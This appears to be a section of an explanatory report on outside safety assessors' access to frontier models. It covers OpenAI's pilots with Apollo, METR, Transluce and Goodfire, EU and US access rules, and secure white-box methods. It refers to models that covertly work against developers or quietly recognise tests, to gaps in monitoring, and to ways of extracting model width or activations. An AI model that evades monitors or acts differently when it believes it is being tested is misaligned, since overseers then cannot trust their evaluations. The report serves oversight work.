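In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its programme. It also linked the programme to a voluntary White House accord. OpenAI said assessors would get some of the internal resources its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needed.

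| Assessor | Subject | Main evidence | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | The public |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records | The public |
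| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, raw reasoning traces, transcripts, internal tests and safety documents | The public and a board committee |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals | OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can choose its own priorities within the selected run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another review of the monitoring system but have not settled the review's scope.

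Apollo planned to send six people for four months and publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It can also redact confidential evidence from the reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

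The rules for conversations are stricter. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This protects readers from rumours, but Apollo may be unable to publish a problem that an employee describes if it left no written record.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes six weeks of access from early December and a fuller assessment intended for early 2027. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It has editorial control over the report, except for redactions and a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

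Under that ban, Transluce couldn't publish the result if it found that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an internal model. The complete findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay the release of a model.

Of the four engagements, Goodfire's is the one built around explanation tools and the least designed to inform the public, though it may well make OpenAI's models safer. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to analyse model internals, and OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work and cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned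 down.

These agreements cover only OpenAI, so they are not evidence of whether Anthropic has kept its own pledge. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Anthropic took part in the *Frontier Risk Report*, but both happened before the pledge, so they can't count towards it.

### The dispute over access

Critics immediately said the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". They are right on this point, since Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the messaging service staff use to discuss their work.

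Von Arx argues that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Suppose someone switched off a monitor for a week during a training run. The records for that week would contain no alerts, and an assessor might take this as a good sign. An engineer who remembered the switch could easily correct the mistake. But if OpenAI hasn't approved that engineer for contact with Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, which could discourage the engineer from coming forward.

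OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back its September promise. According to Mowshowitz, the stated grounds concerned information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz doesn't say whether the dismissals were justified, but he thinks they could make other employees more reluctant to talk to assessors.

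The scope of the work is another concern. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. *Mother Jones*, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and can set different terms for each.

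OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims. One critic, Mowshowitz, welcomes the agreements as a first step, provided broader ones follow.

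The disagreement sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said that assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

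Outsiders therefore can't settle who is right about the negotiations, but they can work out what conclusions a narrow assessment could support. One bad example would disprove the claim that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers, while supporting that claim requires evidence from all the relevant training. If Apollo examined a single stage and found nothing, that would be weak evidence about the other stages.

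Even within one stage, an assessor sees only a sample. If Apollo checked 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no sign of such behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. That would mean 1,000 cases in a run with a million transcripts. This calculation assumes that Apollo would recognise every case it read.

Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That would still be useful if the report listed the evidence Apollo lacked, because OpenAI would then have to defend its refusal in public. Bovens would count that as an informal consequence. Apollo is in a better position than METR and Redwood were in the summer, when they couldn't disclose redactions on their own. Infobae reports that nobody had set a date for Apollo's final report, so the dispute is the programme's most important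 public result so far.

### Payment and independence

Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations either, but it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Transluce also plans to document its working conditions under the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which should make its terms easier to compare with those of other assessors.

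Even an unpaid assessor depends on the developer for access. METR can study an unreleased model only if the company allows it, and the company can decline to invite METR back after an embarrassing report. An assessor worried about losing access may soften a conclusion or avoid a public complaint. Apollo's dispute with OpenAI suggests that this pressure doesn't always work, but there is no way to count the complaints that assessors withheld.

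Financial auditors have a similar problem, since the companies they audit pay them. But the law requires many companies to have an audit and gives auditors a right to see the accounts. OpenAI's assessors negotiated their access, and a developer that dislikes one assessor can choose another or have none.

### What each kind of evidence contributed

Assessors got their most concrete results from company records and code. METR and Redwood found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring through access to code, documents and staff. METR also learned from information about incidents of behaviour that its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol might never have produced. A developer can choose which records to hand over, so an assessor needs some way to find out what else exists.

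Reasoning traces helped assessors investigate why a model did something. In the o3 experiment, researchers could also change the traces, which makes that result stronger than one based on reading them alone. When Apollo tested Opus 4.6, the model's remarks about testing gave Apollo reason not to trust its good behaviour, but they couldn't show what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected a test.

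The contribution of staff interviews is much harder to measure. METR and Redwood had access to some technical staff during the monitoring review, but the public summary doesn't show which information came from staff and which came from code. Interviews probably help most in deciding where to look, and reports seldom record how assessors decided that. Assessors could log which leads came from staff, without naming anyone, so that later agreements could take the interviews' contribution into account.

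Activations have contributed much more to developers' own investigations than to the public findings of outside assessors. The published findings from METR and Apollo mostly do not depend on sparse autoencoders. This pattern may change if Goodfire publishes detailed results from its work at OpenAI, but readers would still need to know what OpenAI's researchers had already found by other means.

No outside assessment so far has isolated the effect of explanation tools on investigators' work. The o3 experiment instead isolated the effect of written evaluation awareness on the model's behaviour. In the other cases, assessors combined several kinds of evidence, and no second team examined the same model without one of those kinds.

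OpenAI could arrange such a comparison under its existing agreements. METR is examining the company's largest reinforcement learning run from transcripts, checkpoints and monitoring records. If Goodfire analysed the internals of the same run, and both teams recorded their findings before seeing each other's, a third party could check which faults were real and which of those only Goodfire had found. A single run wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because the teams differ in skill and experience, but it would at least show whether reading the activations had turned up any real fault that METR missed.

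## Access rules for outside reviewers and the objections to wider access

OpenAI's assessors see only what OpenAI agrees to show them. A law can instead give reviewers access that the developer may not refuse. The European Union has such a law, but only the European Commission and the experts it appoints can use it to look inside a general-purpose model. Most other rules entitle people to documents, test results or a written explanation of a single decision.

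| Rule | Who gets access | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: instructions for deployers | Organisations that use a high-risk system | Documents |
| EU AI Act: individual explanations | People affected by certain decisions | A written explanation |
| EU AI Act: supervision of high-risk systems | National authorities | Documents and training data, with source code as a last resort |
| EU AI Act: evaluation of general-purpose models | The Commission and its experts | Internals, if the Commission demands them |
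| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.4 | Evaluation teams | Internals, "as appropriate" |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Outside evaluators | Possibly internals, but readers disagree |
| California's SB 53 | The public and state officials | Documents |
| New York City's hiring-audit law | An independent auditor, with a summary for the public | Outputs |
| White House accord of September 2026 | An auditor who works with the company | Unspecified |

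### Deployers and the people their decisions affect

If the bank buys a ready-made system to score loan applicants, the seller will have to supply instructions for use once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. A breakdown by nationality might have revealed the fault in the earlier example, where the bank received only an average accuracy figure. The seller must also describe any features that help the bank interpret and explain the output, but the duty to supply instructions doesn't give the bank a right to inspect activations.

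The applicant has the right to ask the bank, but not the developer, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act doesn't name an explanation method or require a test of faithfulness, so the bank can choose among conflicting explanations, which is the problem Bordt and colleagues describe.

EU data protection law gives people a separate right to information about the logic of fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in February 2025, in a case about a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract after failing an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula isn't enough, but that showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. Rerunning the model with changed data can show this, but a SHAP chart can't in general, as Bilodeau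 and colleagues proved. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

### The Commission's power to look inside a model

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it normally starts with documents. It can demand information from a developer, a power that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the foundation of enforcement. A developer that gives an incomplete or misleading answer faces a fine.

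The European Commission's *Article 92*, an online edition of the amended Act, sets out when the AI Office can evaluate a model. It can do so to judge compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate risks on a European scale, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists. The Commission can then demand access to the model. It must state its reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

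*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lists what the European Commission may request, including source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. Steering and activation patching would require this last kind of access. The Commission can request every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. On paper, these powers go further than any of the agreements OpenAI announced in November.

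Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand everything by default. The regulation gives independent researchers no rights. The appointed experts must keep business secrets confidential, and when choosing them, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but it could count against the most experienced assessors, who gained their experience by working with developers.

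These powers also let the Commission impose consequences, the last step of accountability. In urgent cases, it can order a developer to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a breach. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings, and outside experts hired by the developer can usually examine the evidence. A finding based on the label of a sparse autoencoder feature would probably not withstand this review. The Commission's enforcement powers apply only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

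### Two appendices in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Code's terms on access are in two appendices, which appear in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Under Appendix 3.4, teams that evaluate a model should have adequate access to it, including "as appropriate" activations, gradients, raw output scores and reasoning traces, as well as the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, past test results and enough time, which for most evaluations means at least 20 business days.

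Appendix 3.5 entitles independent outside evaluators to adequate access, information and time "pursuant to Appendix 3.4", but keeps the developer's duty to run background checks on people who could access unreleased weights. A developer can do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the developer searches and finds nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days can count as a search. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty.

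Readers of the Code disagree about how much access it gives outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks the Code promises them access to activations and gradients too. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access is the current minimum and white-box access goes beyond the state of the art. Apollo Research says the list in Appendix 3.4 covers access for in-house evaluators, and it wants official guidelines on what outsiders should get.

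The first reading fits the text somewhat better, because Appendix 3.5 refers to the same list and doesn't provide a shorter one for outsiders. But "as appropriate" lets the developer judge first, so an assessor who wants activations has to argue that a particular evaluation needs them.

### American laws and the White House accord

State laws in the United States rely mainly on published documents. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report, for each new frontier model, how far outside evaluators took part in carrying out that framework. The law doesn't require developers to hire evaluators or show them a model's internals. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

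A law can also require an audit without giving the auditor access to the model's internals. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the employer has to publish the ratio, 0.75. The auditor needs only the tool's results and the candidates' sex and ethnicity for this comparison, which can reveal a disparity but not its cause.

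In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that developers decide whether to take part. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Trump in a letter to publish the framework for these reviews. Until the framework is public, outsiders can't tell whether the government's reviewers can examine activations.

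The White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, commits them to working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says the auditor would assess whether a company's controls are working. An auditor could review the company's monitoring in this way without examining what a model represents. The clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) do not specify a form of access. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not set a common auditor or testing method.

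The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. But the accord creates no legal duty, so a company could give its auditor very little access without breaking the law.

### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues made an early case for wider access in 2024, arguing that white-box access lets an auditor attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. They argued that access to documents, code and internal findings also helps the auditor decide where to look. They said audit reports should state what access the auditor had, because readers need this to interpret a report that found no problems.

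Even a small step beyond black-box access can save a lot of work. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous request in one run out of 10,000. An assessor who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a "yes" at least once. An assessor who can see token probabilities may be able to read that probability (0.0001) from a single run. This works if the answer is one known token and the model gives it immediately. If the model reasons first, the probability depends on the reasoning, which can vary between runs, so the assessor again needs many runs.

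Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access in January 2026, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, reasoning traces, earlier checkpoints, versions without safety training | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
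| 2 | Token probabilities, fine-tuning on the assessor's own data, responses of the safety filters | Detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| 3 | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom training objective | Contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the result |

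They think developers could already provide the second level without serious security risks. For explanation tools, though, the important difference is between the second level and the third, because probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching all require the third. An assessor with second-level access can still delete words from a prompt and measure the effect precisely.

Outside evaluators often get less time than the first level of access requires. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the non-profit SecureBio says it agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then got four days. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information is worth less to an evaluator who has no time to use it. This surely applies to activations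 too.

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposed a simpler standard in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*. Under it, outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's internal evaluations use, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative is just as good. For example, Anthropic used steering to suppress evaluation awareness, so its outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

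Their main argument is that models increasingly recognise tests without mentioning it, and a black-box evaluator can't detect this. Apollo and AVERI add that a signal in a model's activations is harder to suppress through training than one in its outputs, though training against a probe can still weaken it.

The equal-access rule is practical because nobody has to define the state of the art, and the standard rises whenever the developer adopts a better tool. The developer also has to justify any refusal. But the rule gives outsiders nothing at a company that doesn't use explanation tools, and it could discourage a company from starting to use them. A developer could also try to avoid the rule by calling its interpretability work "research" instead of evaluation. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it conducts this kind of evaluation.

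Experiments with planted behaviours only partly support the proposal. In AuditBench, white-box tools often added little, and some black-box methods helped more. Equal access is easier to defend as a way to check a developer's claims. For example, Anthropic reports unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of turns, and outsiders can't check that figure through prompting alone because they need the model's activations.

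### Theft and trade secrets

Developers worry most that someone could steal the weights, because a thief would have the whole model and could remove its safeguards. Each outside assessor with access is one more person who could copy the weights, or whose account an attacker could take over.

An assessor can also work out a model's width, which many developers keep secret, without copying the model. A language model produces its token scores by multiplying its last list of activations by a matrix. The length of that list is the model's width. If it is 4,000, every set of scores is a combination of the same 4,000 patterns, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. An assessor who collects more than 4,000 complete sets of scores will find that the extra ones are combinations of the others, which reveals the width.

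Gradients can reveal more about a model than outputs alone. In a linear model with 30 inputs, the gradient is the list of weights, so someone can reconstruct the whole model from a single query that returns the output and its gradient, but would need 31 queries with outputs alone. Language models aren't linear and are far harder to reconstruct, but Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that access to internals makes it easier to recover parts of a model.

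Sharing documents also carries risks. A list of prompts that defeated a safety filter helps an assessor test the filter but would also help an attacker get past it. An assessor who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think safeguards from other industries can manage most of these risks. However, they don't estimate how likely a leak is, and a developer can't undo a leak of its weights.

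### Privacy, cost and too few assessors

Activations can expose personal information. Li and colleagues reconstructed the input text from a model's activations well enough to answer questions about it. A developer that shares activations from real users' conversations may therefore reveal the conversations, even if it has removed the text. Assessors can avoid this by using invented prompts, but then they can't measure how the model behaves with real users.

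Deeper access also takes up the developer's staff time. Staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, and those with the right experience may be busy preparing the same model for release. A long assessment can delay that release. The model may also change during those 20 days, in which case the assessor has tested a version that nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one member of staff as a contact for assessors and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

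The shortage of qualified people will probably take the longest to fix. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary expertise have probably met the developers during their careers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. Anthropic chose Accenture for its first embedded evaluation, and Accenture also has a business relationship with the company to promote its products.

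Regulators need the same people. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and called for higher pay and faster recruitment.

This shortage justifies limiting how many assessments require white-box work, but not refusing it altogether. A few teams could examine the internals of the models with the largest jumps in capability, while others test routine updates without access to the internals.

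### Remote queries that return only approved internals

A developer can let an assessor use a model's internals without sending out the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, examine how to make such evaluations secure. One method is a restricted interface to the developer's servers. In the bank example, it could work like this:

1. The assessor sends 1,000 loan applications and the weights of a nationality probe.
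2. The developer's server checks that the assessor may read the requested layer.
3. The server runs the model and applies the probe to the activations.
4. The assessor gets back 1,000 probabilities and the model's recommendations, but no activations.

The assessor could also ask the server to remove the probe's direction and return the new recommendations. To get a probe, he could send the server labelled examples to train it on.

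Answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a full activation, so the server has to limit how much information it releases over time as well as what each request may contain. For example, if an activation has two numbers, a probe with weights (1, 0) returns the first and one with weights (0, 1) returns the second. In the same way, 4,000 suitable probes recover every number in an activation of 4,000 numbers.

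A daily limit on the data sent to an assessor can protect a model's weights without stopping the assessor's work. For example, a model with 100 billion two-byte weights takes up 200 gigabytes. If the server sends at most 100 megabytes a day, copying the weights would take at least 2,000 days, even if every byte sent were part of them. An activation of 4,000 two-byte numbers takes up 8 kilobytes, so the same limit allows 12,500 activations a day, more than enough to train a probe. But a daily limit can't protect small secrets, such as the model's width.

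The assessor has to trust that the server runs the right model and returns genuine results. Security staff want a log of everything an assessor does, but a developer that reads the log can learn the test and prepare the next model for it. The Code bars developers from storing or analysing an assessor's inputs and outputs without permission, and the Commission can order a developer to turn off logging during the Commission's own evaluations. As a compromise, an independent party could hold the log and open it only if a leak is suspected.

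### Secure computing and on-site work

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. It can reduce how much a developer and an outside assessor need to trust each other, because the assessor can test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the tests. The developer sends in encrypted weights and the assessor sends in encrypted tests. The chip then produces a signed statement of which software it is running. Once both sides have checked the statement, they release their keys, and the enclave runs the tests and sends out only the results they agreed to share.

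The signed statement shows which software ran, but the assessor still needs proof that the weights belong to the model on sale. The developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and use the same fingerprint for the commercial service. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Yadav and colleagues used for explanations of predictive models, could provide similar assurance without special hardware but require much more computation. An enclave can also leak secrets through its results if the two sides agree to release too much.

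On-site work needs less new technology. The assessor works in the developer's offices on the developer's computers, using an account that expires automatically and gives access only to what the task requires. The developer can ban personal devices and have staff escort visitors. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries use such measures routinely. The assessor can also question engineers in person, but the developer controls the room and the equipment, and often chooses the engineers.

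Developers have tried these methods to very different extents:

- Remote access to partial internals has a track record. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data and see token probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government institutes details of their safety filters.
- On-site work is newer. METR and Redwood did it at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.
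- Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs aren't ready for reliable use on a large scale, according to Charnock and colleagues. Enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box access on a closed model, though they relied on public information. Apollo and AVERI suggest isolated environments for this work but leave the technical details to researchers. The claim that secure methods can make white-box assessments safe is plausible but largely untested on closed models.

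### What a white-box finding must contain

Even if an assessor with access finds something, a board member or judge who reads the report probably can't interpret an activation. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested how to present such material. An evidence package is a set of entries that a report can cite individually, each with a text, its source and its caveats.

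Yoo had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. The passage and instructions stayed the same, and only the package changed. One package contained surface evidence, such as quoted passages and notes on the issues. Another contained white-box evidence from Gemma 2 2B, including sparse autoencoder labels and logit lens readouts. A third, the hybrid, contained both. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5:

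| Measure | Surface evidence | White-box evidence | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.68 | 4.60 | 4.70 |
| Claims tied to the passage | 4.52 | 3.25 | 4.50 |
| Usefulness to an auditor | 4.68 | 4.00 | 4.92 |
| Misuse of evidence (lower is better) | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.13 |

White-box evidence alone made the reports less useful. The hybrid made them slightly more useful than surface evidence did, but it also led to more misuse in all 60 cases. Its package averaged about 23 entries, compared with about three in the surface package, so the gain in usefulness might come from having more material.

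In another condition, Yoo secretly replaced the white-box entries with entries from a different case. The reports still cited 9.65 entries on average, almost as many as the 10.13 they cited when the entries were relevant. In 39 of the 60 cases, the report was largely correct about the passage but seriously misused the evidence. Only three of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. The number of technical citations was therefore a poor guide to how well a report used its evidence.

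The auditor was a small AI model, so human auditors might do better. The task also gave it a passage that already contained the answer. An overseer looking for a hidden fault has no such passage, so they need something else to check the internal evidence against. The unaltered model's behaviour is usually the best candidate.

For the bank's nationality probe, a usable entry would contain:

- the claim in plain words: the model infers nationality from surnames and uses it in its recommendations;
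- the effect: removing the nationality direction changed 60 of 1,000 recommendations;
- a control: removing a random direction of the same size changed, say, four;
- a check without the tool: swapping the surnames in the same applications shifted the recommendations in the same way;
- the conditions: the model version, the layer, the applications tested, and who chose them;
- the limits: the direction may also carry the spelling of the name, and the developer didn't share its training data.

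A board member can compare 60 with four and understand the surname test without knowing what a probe is, and a specialist can use the conditions to repeat the work. If the entry gave only the probe's accuracy, neither could tell whether nationality had affected anyone's loan.

Whoever commissions the report can use Yoo's test by slipping a few entries from another model into the package before an analyst or an AI agent writes it up. If the report cites those entries as support, whoever commissioned it should check its other technical citations before acting on it.
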